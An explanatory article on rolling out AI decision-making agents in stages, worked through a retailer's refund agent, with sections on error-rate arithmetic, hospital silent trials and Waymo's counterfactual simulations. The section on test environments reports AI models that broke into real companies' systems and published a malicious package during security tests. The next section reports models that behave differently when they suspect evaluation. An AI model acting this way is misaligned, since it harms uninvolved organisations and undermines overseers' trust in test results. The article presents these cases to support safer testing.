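# Staged Rollout of AI Systems That Make Decisions: From Prototype to Scale

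## What staged rollout is and what it trades

Staged rollout means introducing a new system in steps. At each step the system affects more real cases, and the people responsible for it review the results before deciding whether to continue, wait, or go back. Software companies have released updates this way for more than a decade. Hospitals and self-driving car makers have their own versions, and organisations now apply the method to AI agents. These are programs built on language models that carry out tasks in many steps and act through other software, for instance by issuing a payment or changing a customer's record.

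Some faults in a new system appear only when it does real work. A company that releases the system to everyone at once learns quickly, but any fault affects every customer. Staged rollout limits the damage by starting small. Its main drawbacks are the extra time it takes and the expense of running the old system alongside the new one.

### The five stages

Suppose an online retailer's staff decide refund requests, and the retailer wants an AI agent to decide them instead. The agent is the *candidate*, the system under consideration. The staff are the *incumbent*, the term for whatever makes the decisions now, whether people, older software or an earlier version of the same agent.

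In the *prototype stage*, the retailer runs the candidate on past or simulated requests. Staff still decide every real refund, and only the developers see what the candidate would have done. A wrong answer can't cost customers money as long as the test isn't connected to live external systems. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on how the company's engineers introduce changes, warns that artificial traffic sent to a billing system might trigger calls to credit card providers, who would then charge real customers. A more common problem is that a good score on past cases inspires too much confidence.

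In *shadow mode*, the candidate receives live requests. The retailer records its decisions but carries none of them out, and the staff still act. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), a proposal for managing upgrades to AI components, defines the stage the same way, with both versions running on the same live inputs and only the old one controlling what happens. Hospitals call this a silent trial. Only reviewers see the output, so the risks are mostly indirect. A second system now handles customers' data, and it may interfere with the first. If the two share a cache, for example, the copied traffic can distort measurements of speed.

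In a *canary*, the candidate decides a small, limited share of real requests and the incumbent handles the rest. The candidate's decisions reach customers and move real money, so a wrong decision now harms someone. Limiting the share reduces the number of people harmed.

In the *steady state*, the candidate handles the full intended workload under routine monitoring. Every customer sees its output, while staff review some fraction of it, the *review share*. A fault that harmed one customer a week in the canary can now harm many a day, and there are fewer reviewers per decision to notice it. *Scale* means growth beyond that workload in volume, kinds of task or permissions. For example, the retailer might let the agent approve larger refunds or close accounts. The danger is that people will treat a good record on small refunds as evidence about large ones.

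*Exposure* is the number of real decisions the candidate can affect, weighted by the harm each could do, so a hundred decisions on $20 refunds expose the retailer less than a hundred on $2,000 refunds. *Promotion* moves the candidate to a stage with more exposure, and *demotion* moves it back. A *gate* is the set of written conditions that must hold before a promotion. In *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a survey of AI systems that help run online services, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) call promotion "a reversible operational decision, not a permanent property of a model". They would return a system to shadow mode if, for example, it took unsupported actions more often.

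Other writers divide the path into different stages. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a text on systems that learn by trial and error, lists six steps, three of which fall within the prototype stage: held-out scenarios, simulator stress tests and replay on a software copy of the real installation. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, goes straight from an offline audit to a canary, but adds that for an agent that can modify records, shadow mode or a person's approval of each action may be more suitable than live execution. The order hardly varies, with exposure rising from one stage to the next.

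### From app updates to agents

*Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) describes phased release as a series of randomised comparisons in which the share of users on the new version grows until the company either launches it fully or drops it. The method became routine with mobile apps. By 2013, Google had opened staged rollouts to all Android developers, and its advice was to start with a small percentage of users and watch crash reports (*android apps and staged rollouts*, 2013). In an example schedule from the Android Developers Blog (2018), employees try the release first, 10% of users (10,000 people) can get it on Wednesday, and everyone can get it on Thursday if the crash reports and feedback look good.

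Apple fixes the schedule in advance. According to Apple's *Release a version update in phases*, the update goes to 1% of users with automatic updates on the first day, then 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, and reaches 100% on the seventh. Anyone can download the new version manually on the first day, and the developer can pause the rollout for up to 30 days in total. On Google Play, the percentage rises only when the developer raises it, according to Google's *Release app updates with staged rollouts*. Li and colleagues propose an algorithm that sets the percentage based on the results so far.

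On a company's own servers, the same idea is called canary release. *Canary Release* (2014), an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, traces the name to the canaries that miners carried to warn them of toxic gas. The operator routes a few users to the new version, watches for problems, and routes them back to the old one if something breaks. Facebook's first canary reached only its own employees. Google's engineers say not to rely on tests alone, because a test environment is never identical to the live one and the tests probably don't cover every situation that will arise.

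Staged rollout developed around software that shows people a screen or answers a query. Faults in such software tend to appear as crashes, errors or slow responses, and the old version is usually still available. Software that takes actions is harder to release in stages.

An agent may respond differently to the same input. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, point out that it also changes the environment it works in, so a misreading in its first step can carry through dozens of later ones before anything looks wrong. Their example is a bank that hands loan approval to an agent and so brings new risks into the rest of its operations. A single mistake can also do more harm when a system can act. If an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, a chatbot may produce misleading text, while an agent with tools may run unauthorised code or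 leak data (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*). Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, observe that one mishandled action at Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million users, can cause a significant loss. Lonkar stresses that restoring the earlier version does not reverse what the agent has already done.

Wrong decisions by an AI system are also harder to detect than most app bugs. A wrongly approved refund looks the same in the logs as a correct one and triggers no crash report, so somebody has to review the case to tell whether it was right.

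Published evidence on agents that act is still thin. Of the 22 systems built on language models that Zhao and colleagues audited, 14 only advised people, six investigated problems but couldn't change anything, and two could make changes. Neither of those two came with a controlled comparison of outcomes in live operation. The audit covers only published systems in one field, so it doesn't show everything companies run privately. With so little published evidence, much of the guidance on later stages rests on experience with other kinds of software.

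### Four costs and four uncertainties

Staged rollout has four drawbacks. It uses extra *computing*, since in shadow mode the retailer pays for the agent's decisions without acting on them. It requires *human review* to find out whether decisions were right. *Delay* loses money whenever the candidate is better than the incumbent, and Li and colleagues note that this loss adds up quickly at companies that release thousands of features a year. Finally, errors in decisions that take effect cause *harm*.

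What the retailer gets in return is less uncertainty, and that too comes in four kinds, which do not shrink together.

A team can first test the agent on past requests, which takes little effort and shows whether it works on known cases. Running the agent in shadow mode then helps show whether live requests resemble the past ones. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide to agents for smaller companies, lists problems that tend to surface in shadow mode, including missing data, fragile connections between systems, and unrecorded corrections that employees had been making. Records of old refunds, for example, may show only the results after those corrections.

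Shadow mode also can't show what the agent's actions cause. A customer whose request the agent refuses may complain, rephrase the request or leave, but customers can't react to a shadow decision because they never learn of it. Only a candidate that acts can supply this evidence, which is the main argument for having a canary. Zhao and colleagues turn this point into a rule that no claim about a system should go beyond the highest stage at which someone has evaluated it.

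The fourth uncertainty is how often rare severe errors occur. A *severe error* is a mistake that does far more damage than an ordinary one, such as paying a large fraudulent claim. This uncertainty is not tied to any one stage, and it shrinks slowly as people check more decisions.

### The arithmetic of exposure

Suppose the retailer receives 10,000 refund requests a day. Each decision by the agent costs $0.10 in computing, and each human review costs $3. An ordinary error costs $80 and a severe one $2,000. Running the agent on every request costs $1,000 a day, and having people check them all costs $30,000.

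The expected harm from one kind of error is a product:

expected harm = error rate × number of decisions × cost per error

If the agent makes an ordinary error in 1% of cases, the harm at full volume is 0.01 × 10,000 × $80, or $8,000 a day. At 1% of volume, it is $80 a day. Google applies the same calculation to failed requests. A release that fails 20% of the time on 5% of the traffic adds one percentage point to the overall failure rate.

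For severe errors the retailer does not know the rate, and it may well have seen none. Let *p* be the chance of a severe error in any one decision. If decisions are independent, the chance that *n* of them contain no severe error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* that a clean record leaves reasonably open is the one at which such a record would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and so

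*p* ≈ 3/*n*

In medicine, this 95% upper bound on the severe-error rate is called the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting operations with no complications, and stated it for samples of more than 30.

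Checking 1,500 refunds without finding a severe error gives an upper bound of 3/1,500, or 0.2%, on the severe error rate. The review costs $4,500. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the record cannot show that. At full volume, a rate of 0.2% would mean 20 severe errors a day.

| Share of requests the agent decides | Decisions a day | Severe errors a day at 0.2% | Cost of those errors a day | Time for 1,500 decisions to arrive |
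|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.2 | $400 | 15 days |
| 10% | 1,000 | 2 | $4,000 | 1.5 days |
| 100% | 10,000 | 20 | $40,000 | under 4 hours |

The retailer knows equally little in every row. At 1% of volume, its exposure is a hundredth of its exposure at full volume, and it can probably tolerate one severe error every five days while it learns more.

The last column shows the drawback. If the true rate is 0.2%, 1,500 decisions that take effect will produce three severe errors on average, whether they are made over two weeks or in one morning. Giving the agent a small share of decisions limits the damage done before anyone notices a problem, but it does not reduce the number of errors made in gathering the same evidence. Suppose a severe error takes two days to discover. At full volume, the agent will have made 20,000 decisions by then and perhaps 40 severe errors, at a cost of $80,000.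 At 1%, it will have made 200 decisions, with an expected cost of $800. The case for a small canary is therefore stronger in organisations that take longer to discover their mistakes.

In shadow mode, the retailer could reach the same 0.2% bound in a day, with no refund at risk, for $1,000 of computing and $4,500 of review. But the bound would cover only what the agent decides, not what happens once customers and payment systems respond.

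The formula also assumes that reviewers catch every severe error and that the decisions are independent. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises readers to ask how thorough the search was when a study reports zero events. If the retailer's reviewers catch only half of all severe errors, the bound doubles to 0.4%. Lonkar warns that treating several cases from one user's session as independent can understate the uncertainty. Similarly, 1,500 refunds for the same faulty kettle would give the retailer little information about anything else.

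A tighter bound requires proportionately more clean decisions. To lower the bound to 0.01%, which still allows one severe error a day at full volume, the retailer would need 30,000 of them. Checking them would cost $90,000, and collecting them at 1% of volume would take 300 days.

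## Prototype: what tests can show before live data

The retailer can run its first test on refund requests that staff have already settled, and developers can reuse these requests as often as they like.

### From old cases to a score

The retailer starts by collecting cases. A random sample of last year's requests will consist mostly of small, easy ones, so if the retailer is worried about large claims, it needs to add more of them and score them separately. Each file should contain only what staff knew when they made the decision. If a later note about fraud stays in the file, the agent gets a hint that it won't have in live work. Staff got some of the old decisions wrong, so the retailer can't use them as an answer key.

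The developers then freeze the candidate. Lonkar treats the model, prompt, memory, tools and operating limits as one configuration. Changing any of them creates a new candidate with no test results of its own.

For the test, developers replace the payment system and the customer database with simulated tools, programs that accept the same commands and return realistic answers without moving money. The old record supplies those answers as long as the agent takes the same steps as the staff did, but often it takes different ones. For example, the agent may ask for a photograph of the broken kettle when the staff never did, and the simulator then has to make up a reply. From that point on, the result depends partly on how well the developers guessed what the customer would have sent.

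Developers can also use simulated tools to test how an agent handles failures, such as whether it pays a refund twice when the payment system stops responding partway through. Few teams seem to run such tests. Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7–8% of tests covered security, performance, resilience and similar requirements, and most of those dealt with security.

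An agent's final message may report a refund that never went through, so developers need to score more than that message. They can inspect the simulated account to see whether the right customer received the right amount exactly once. They also need the record of the agent's steps, which Huo and colleagues call the trajectory. Only this record shows whether the agent opened a stranger's file on the way to a correct refund, which would still be a failure.

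An agent's answers vary between runs, so it makes sense to run each case several times. Running 2,000 cases five times each would cost the retailer $1,000 in computing, but the results would not count as 10,000 independent cases. Huo and colleagues find no widely accepted standard for how much agent testing is enough.

At $3 a decision, human review soon becomes the main expense, so a team may use another language model to score decisions instead. That scorer can be consistently biased. Lonkar warns that it may favour a candidate's style, so an agent that writes tidy explanations could score higher without deciding any better. The team can guard against this by having people score a sample of the same cases, without knowing which system made each decision, and measuring how far the model's scores differ from theirs.

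### Why tuning cases cannot be the final test

Suppose the agent fails on some of the 2,000 old cases, and the developers adjust its prompt until it passes them all. The changes may have fixed a general weakness or only fitted the prompt to those cases, and the developers can't tell which by testing on the same cases again.

Luck has the same effect, even if nobody fits anything on purpose. An agent with a severe error rate of 0.15% has about a 5% chance of making no severe errors in 2,000 cases. If the team tries 20 such versions, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one version makes none is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The team would naturally pick that version, but its clean record would be very little evidence that its severe error rate is low.

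Lonkar therefore divides the cases into three sets. Developers use the first for building and debugging, and the second for comparing designs. They keep the third, the audit set, for the frozen candidate, and look at it only after setting the measures and pass marks. If they use an audit result to change the agent, they need new cases to audit the changed version. A developer who hears that the agent failed on foreign orders can tune for them without opening the file, so labelling it "test set" is not enough. Lonkar recommends logging who has seen which results.

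### Lonkar's adoption rule

Lonkar's rule for adopting a new version has three parts:

- On at least one main measure, the candidate must beat the incumbent by a set margin, *δ*.
- On every protected measure, it may fall short of a fixed reference version by no more than a set tolerance, *ε*.
- It must pass every mandatory check, whatever its scores.

The retailer might choose correct decisions as the main measure, and protect speed and the treatment of customers who write in other languages. It must set *δ* and *ε* before seeing the results. The reference version stays fixed because small losses add up. If each update could be one percentage point worse than the one before and still pass, the tenth could be ten points worse than the original.

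Mandatory checks cover, for example, which tools the agent may use, which data it may read and which actions need a person's approval. Lonkar would also exclude rare catastrophes from the averages and set separate limits for them. One ruinous payment in 2,000 decisions lowers the average score by only 0.05 percentage points, so a slight improvement elsewhere would hide it.

Since nobody can observe the true gain directly, the rule relies on a cautious estimate of it. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the candidate passes on the main measure if this lower bound is at least *δ*:

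lower bound = *d* − √(2 ln(1/*e*)/*n*) − [*w* + √(8 ln(1/*e*)/*m*)]

Here *d* is the average gain over *n* audit cases, as measured by the automatic scorer. The team scores decisions on a separate set of *m* cases both automatically and with a more trustworthy procedure, such as blind marking by people, and *w* is the average amount by which the automatic scorer overstated the gain. The square roots allow for chance, and *e* is the risk of error that the team accepts in each of the two estimates. The team lowers *e* with each further candidate so that the total risk across all candidates stays below a chosen limit, such as 5%.

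Ignoring chance, suppose the scorer reports a gain of six percentage points but overstates it by five. The true gain is one point, so a retailer that required two would keep its staff in charge. The retailer has to measure *w* again for each candidate, because an update can change the agent's style, which can change the scorer's bias.

Lonkar tested the rule in simulation, not on a real agent. Each of 3,000 simulated campaigns contained ten candidates, and each candidate had an even chance of being beneficial or harmful. Harmful candidates were 0.10 worse than the incumbent, and the rule required a gain of 0.05. When the scorer overrated candidates by 0.25, a harmful one appeared to gain 0.15. Without calibration, the rule accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 campaigns. About three campaigns in 3,000 would be expected to contain no harmful candidates, so the uncalibrated rule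 probably failed in every campaign that contained one. With calibration, the rule accepted no harmful candidates. When the scorer overrated candidates by only 0.10, even the uncalibrated rule rejected every harmful candidate, since none appeared to gain anything.

Calibration failed completely when the calibration cases were unrepresentative. Lonkar ran a version in which those cases showed a bias of 0.05 while the true bias was 0.25. Harmful candidates then appeared to gain 0.10 even after the correction, and all 3,000 campaigns accepted at least one. A retailer that calibrated its scorer on simple refunds and then used it on disputed ones could make the same mistake.

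The rule also needs many cases. In Lonkar's planning example, which has three measures and a true gain 0.10 above the pass mark, the first candidate needs about 84,600 observations per measure, about 67,700 of them for calibration. Having people mark the calibration cases at $3 each would cost the retailer roughly $200,000. With only 2,000 calibration cases, the allowance for chance in the calibration alone would be about 15 percentage points. Lonkar describes these bounds as conservative, and tighter methods exist. For an organisation of the retailer's size, the three-part structure is probably more useful than this formula.

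### What 2,000 old refunds show

The retailer settles for a smaller test in which people review every result. It runs the frozen agent once on 2,000 old requests that weren't used for tuning. Computing costs $200 and review costs $6,000. Reviewers find no severe errors, so the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3/2,000, or 0.15%, on the severe error rate. At full volume, that rate would mean 15 severe errors a day, costing $30,000.

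The test is much better at identifying bad agents than at confirming that an agent is good. An agent with a severe error rate of 1% would almost certainly make at least one severe error in 2,000 cases. An agent with a rate of 0.05%, which means five severe errors a day at full volume, would have a 37% chance of making none.

The bound is valid only for cases like the old ones. It would not cover requests involving a new product line, a changed returns policy or a new kind of fraud, and hospitals run silent trials largely because live data can differ from old records in this way. The bound is also weaker for less common types of request. If only 40 of the 2,000 requests were for more than $1,000, the clean record on those 40 supports a bound no tighter than 3/40, or 7.5%, and severe errors are most likely on large claims.

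### When a test reaches real systems

All of this assumes that the test itself does no harm. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in test environments built by an outside partner gave them access.

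In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library programmers use to install Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

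Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The earliest incident took place in January, but Anthropic discovered the first three only in July, after OpenAI disclosed a breakout of its own. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions either.

Anthropic first attributed the incidents mainly to an operational failure, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September it had instead concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and their conduct reckless. Researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Testers therefore need to seal the test environment even when they have told the model that it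 is sealed.

In a separate incident, Mythos 5 was being tested by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI paused its riskiest security tests, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists what it changed before resuming, including tighter control of internet access and live monitoring of each run.

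These models had been instructed to attack something, and Anthropic had switched off the safeguards it normally ships with them. The company considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and a refund agent under test is a much milder case. But the retailer could easily make the same configuration mistake, for example by leaving a working payment key in the test environment. It should keep real credentials out, block outgoing connections and test the block before the first run. Someone should also watch the runs as they happen. Anthropic believes that checking the internet paths and monitoring in real time would have helped it find its own problem sooner.

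### Whether tested behaviour carries over

Testing an agent on old requests also assumes that it treats them as it would live ones. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one pre-release test. If considering this changes how a model behaves, its test score is a poor guide to its live error rate, however many cases the test includes.

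The size and direction of the effect are uncertain. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the results in opposite directions. A refund agent that mistook a batch of old requests for a fraud test might refuse more of them than it would in live work, and the retailer would then underestimate how many refunds the agent would approve after launch.

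Anthropic also looks for signs of this awareness inside its models. In 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, reviewers linked the model's sense of being tested to a concrete choice it made, up from 32% for the earlier Opus 5. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed those choices. Without such an estimate, nobody can correct a test score for the effect.

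Developers can remove obvious signs of a test, such as customers named "Test", but they can't predict everything a model will treat as a sign. During the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took the correct year, 2026, as proof that its environment was staged.

Bad results in prototype tests deserve more weight than good ones. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the AISI incident in simulation and found that the model often attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to count bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model reasons that nothing is real. The retailer should therefore count a severe error on an old refund in full, and treat the 0.15% bound from its clean record as somewhat optimistic.

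## Shadow mode: running on live inputs without acting

The agent made no severe errors on the retailer's 2,000 old refunds. The retailer now gives it this week's requests, but staff still decide every one.

### One request, step by step

A customer writes that her kettle arrived with a cracked lid and asks for her $60 back. The retailer's system sends the message to a member of staff as usual. It also sends the agent a copy, with the order and delivery records as they stand at that moment. If the agent gets the records an hour later, they may already include the staff member's decision.

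The staff member approves the refund and the customer gets her money. The agent also decides to approve it and calls the payment tool. Software between the agent and the payment system intercepts the call and records the amount, the account and the agent's reasons, without making the payment. Giving the agent credentials that can't make payments is safer still, because then a bug in the interceptor can't cause a payment. Reading can also do harm, because staff may overlook a message that the system marked as read when the agent opened it.

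Developers also have to choose what to tell the agent after blocking a call. An error message may lead it to retry or look for another way to pay. If the tool reports success, the agent carries on as though the customer had been paid. GitHub's service for running AI agents, which opened in public preview in June, avoids both problems. It gives the agent an identifier for the queued action, and *Safe Outputs* (GitHub, 2026) specifies that this confirms only that the system has recorded the request. Even so, an agent that checks the customer's account later may find the refund that staff paid and conclude that its own would be a duplicate.

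GitHub's *Safe Rollout* advises teams to save each prediction when the agent makes it rather than reconstruct it from logs later, because by then the customer's file may have changed or the agent may be a newer version.

Some weeks later, the retailer compares both decisions with what it has since learned. By then, the kettle may have come back undamaged, or an expert may have reviewed the file without knowing who made which decision. GitHub recommends recording whether a person or a program made each later change to a file, because not every change is a correction. For example, if a script closes unanswered requests as "refused", those refusals are not evidence that the agent was wrong to approve them.

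### Why agreement is not correctness

The quickest measure is how often the agent agrees with staff. It needs no expert, but agents with the same agreement rate can have very different error rates. Suppose staff decide 95% of requests correctly and the agent agrees with them on 95%. If staff were wrong in every disagreement, the agent is always right. If staff were right in every disagreement, the agent is right only 90% of the time and makes twice as many errors as the staff.

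Reviewing the disagreements narrows the range. At 10,000 requests a day there would be 500 disagreements, and checking them all would cost $1,500. The review would still miss errors that staff and agent share, such as both approving the same convincing fraud, so reviewers also need a random sample of cases where the two agree.

Sometimes staff and the agent make different decisions that are both acceptable. For example, staff might ask for a photograph where the agent would ask for a serial number. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) calls this the multiple paths problem. In the system it describes, a model learns from logs of what support staff do, then suggests actions to them, and the developers track how often staff accept. Acceptance is a fairer measure than matching because staff can accept a step they wouldn't have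 thought of themselves. But they may also accept a suggestion simply because it is on the screen, which a shadow run avoids by hiding the agent's answer from them.

Later outcomes are better evidence than agreement, but they are often missing for the cases that matter most. When staff refuse a refund, the customer may never send the kettle back, so the retailer can't find out whether it was broken or whether an agent that would have approved the refund was right. *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in cardiology. AI models can check a cheap electrical recording of the heart for signs of structural heart disease, but only an expensive ultrasound scan can confirm the diagnosis. Developers therefore know the diagnosis only for patients whose doctors ordered the scan, and a model's accuracy on those patients may not carry over to everyone else.

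A shadow run can also end before outcomes are known. Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, ran a commercial system silently for two months in seven hospital trusts around Manchester, where it read 13,802 chest X-rays. The team assumed that 1% of the patients had cancer rather than following them up to find out, and tested how well the system detected cancer on 1,282 older X-rays from patients with confirmed disease. With the settings they chose, it flagged 95.9% of those cancers. It flagged 21.6% of the live X-rays, which the hospitals could use to estimate their workload.

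The reported negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients without cancer, was 99.95%. At a prevalence of 1%, a system that flagged nobody would score 99%, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. The older set also left out cancers that didn't show on the X-ray or that the original report had missed. The live run measured how often the system flagged patients, and all the evidence on missed cancers came from past cases.

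### Silent trials in hospitals

A clear example of what live inputs can reveal comes from the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports on a model for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor urine drainage. The model uses ultrasound images to predict which kidneys have an obstruction that will need surgery.

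The team measured the model's performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen obstructed kidney higher than a randomly chosen unobstructed one. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. On a random fifth of the original data, the model's AUROC was 0.90.

From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran the model on new patients and hid its predictions from the doctors. On 523 kidney images from 150 patients, its AUROC was 0.50. At the cut-off the team had set in advance, it flagged every kidney as obstructed, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity was 0%.

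The researchers suspected three causes. The new patients were younger, at 35 weeks on average against 61, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side. Giving the model each patient's age and kidney side raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The third suspect, the file format, turned out to be the main cause. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team converted the new images to JPEGs, the AUROC rose to 0.85.

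The team had measured that 0.85 on the same images they used to find the fault, so they needed new ones. They retrained the model on both sets and ran another silent trial on 711 images from 202 patients, in which the model scored 0.91. It caught 97% of obstructed kidneys but also flagged almost half of the healthy ones. The initial random test could not have revealed the format problem because its images came from the same collection as the training images. Joshi and colleagues argue that comparing the two groups of patients beforehand could have saved the team time.

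Most drops are smaller. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (Rigny, Biggart and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts whether a heart patient at Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, will stay more than three days. The model was right for 88% of test patients and for 77.6% of the 1,052 admissions during six months of silent running. The error rate nearly doubled, from 12% to 22.4%, though the researchers describe the live results as consistent with the test.

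It is hard to say how common such drops are, because hospitals run and report silent trials in very different ways. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov et al., 2026) screened 891 articles published between 2015 and 2025 and found 75 that qualified. Nearly all reported AUROC or similar technical scores. Far fewer checked the model's outputs against what clinicians on the spot established about the patient, and the thoroughness of those checks varied. The review also found relatively little about how staff would work with the tool. No formal guidelines for silent trials exist, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Melissa McCradden, who worked on both the review and the Toronto trial, wants such trials to become mandatory.

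Evidence from systems that act is thinner, and much of it comes from simulation. *Governed Capability Evolution* tested upgrades to a simulated robot arm and reports that shadow runs revealed 40% of the faults that isolated tests had missed.

### The missing branch

The hospital models each made one prediction about a patient, whereas an agent takes several steps, and each step depends on the result of the previous one.

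Suppose a customer reports a broken kettle. Staff ask for a photograph, and she sends one. They ask whether she wants a replacement or a refund. She chooses the refund, and staff pay her $60.

The agent's reply to the customer's opening message would have told her to post the kettle back. She never sees that reply, so she sends the photograph that staff asked for. The retailer then gives the agent the real conversation so far, and the agent asks, as staff did, whether she wants a replacement or a refund. At the last step it approves $60.

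In the log, the agent matched staff on two steps out of three and reached the same result. But if the agent had been in charge, its first decision would have changed the conversation, and it would never have seen the photograph. The customer might have posted the kettle, complained or given up. The log can't show which, because it only records the conversation that staff had, and the agent's last two decisions were responses to that conversation.

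The gap grows with the number of steps. If the agent matches staff on 90% of steps, and the steps are independent, it stays on the staff's path through 73% of three-step conversations but only 35% of ten-step ones. The conversations in which it stays on the path are probably easier, so its record on them doesn't represent the rest. This matters less for a rule that only chooses which of the agent's finished decisions go to a person, because the retailer can test that rule on saved runs.

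Joshi and colleagues recommend off-policy evaluation, which uses past records to estimate what would have happened if decisions had been made differently. This can recover some of the outcomes that shadow mode can't observe. One version gives extra weight to cases where the incumbent happened to act as the candidate would have. For example, if staff sometimes ask customers to post the item back, their records show what those customers did next. The method fails where staff never took that action. It can also mislead if staff asked only the customers they already suspected, a problem that random assignment in a canary removes.

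### How Waymo reconstructs what would have happened

Self-driving developers have worked on this problem for years. In 2019, Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix with a trained operator at the wheel. When the operator took over, the software's own branch of events ended, and nobody could observe whether it would have crashed. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe how the company fills in those branches:

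1. Engineers take the car's position, speed and sensor recordings from the moment of the takeover, and simulate where the same version of the software would have driven.
2. They check whether this path overlaps at any moment with the recorded path of another road user.
3. If it does, they replace the other person's recorded movements with a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision.
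4. If the two still touch, they estimate the severity from the speed and angle of impact.

The third step is needed because other people would have reacted to the software's driving. In the paper's example, the car slows for a pedestrian near a crossing. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and resumes speed, so the driver behind never brakes. If engineers replay that driver's recorded path behind a car that does slow down, the simulation shows a crash that a real driver would probably have avoided.

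More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact. Including a further 65,000 miles driven with no operator, Waymo reported 47 contacts, 18 actual and 29 simulated. Over 60% of these contacts therefore depend on the quality of the simulation. The paper calls such results "informative, but not definitive". Its models of other road users give only one response to each situation, while real drivers differ in how quickly they react.

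*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) says that getting those reactions right is critical, and the company considers neither simulation nor road driving sufficient by itself. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) points out that if a safety monitor brakes and nothing happens, that doesn't prove the braking was necessary, so someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without it. In its worked example, 50,000 decisions include only four errors, so mislabelling four correct decisions as errors would double the estimated error rate.

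Waymo has to predict only a few seconds of movement, and people can brake and steer only so fast. A refund conversation may last days, and the customer can write anything. The retailer could use a language model to play the customer from the point where the agent does something different from what the staff did. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a company with about 140 million customers that tests its service agents on simulated customers before any live use. In a live comparison, the share of requests resolved without staff was 4.9 percentage points higher for a bank-card management agent developed this way than for the company's card-delivery agent. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how closely the simulated customers resembled real ones.

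### How well open-loop scores predict control

Engineers call a test *open-loop* if the system's decisions don't affect its later inputs, and *closed-loop* if they do. Shadow mode and replaying old refunds are both open-loop. Researchers have compared open-loop and closed-loop scores for the same systems, mostly using a simulator for the closed-loop test.

For cars, how well open-loop results predict closed-loop driving depends heavily on the open-loop measure. A common measure is the distance between the planned path and a human driver's path, which resembles agreement with staff. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, compared 83 driving planners and found almost no relation between this distance and how well the planners drove in simulation. The best open-loop measure, which directly scored collisions, staying on the road and progress, accounted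 for about 70% of the variation in closed-loop scores.

Cao and colleagues raised this to 80% by adding a second stage. They created camera views from positions near where the human driver had ended up after four seconds, then tested each planner from those positions, giving most weight to the ones closest to where its own plan would have taken the car. A retailer could similarly write several possible customer replies in advance and give most weight to those that fit what the agent had asked.

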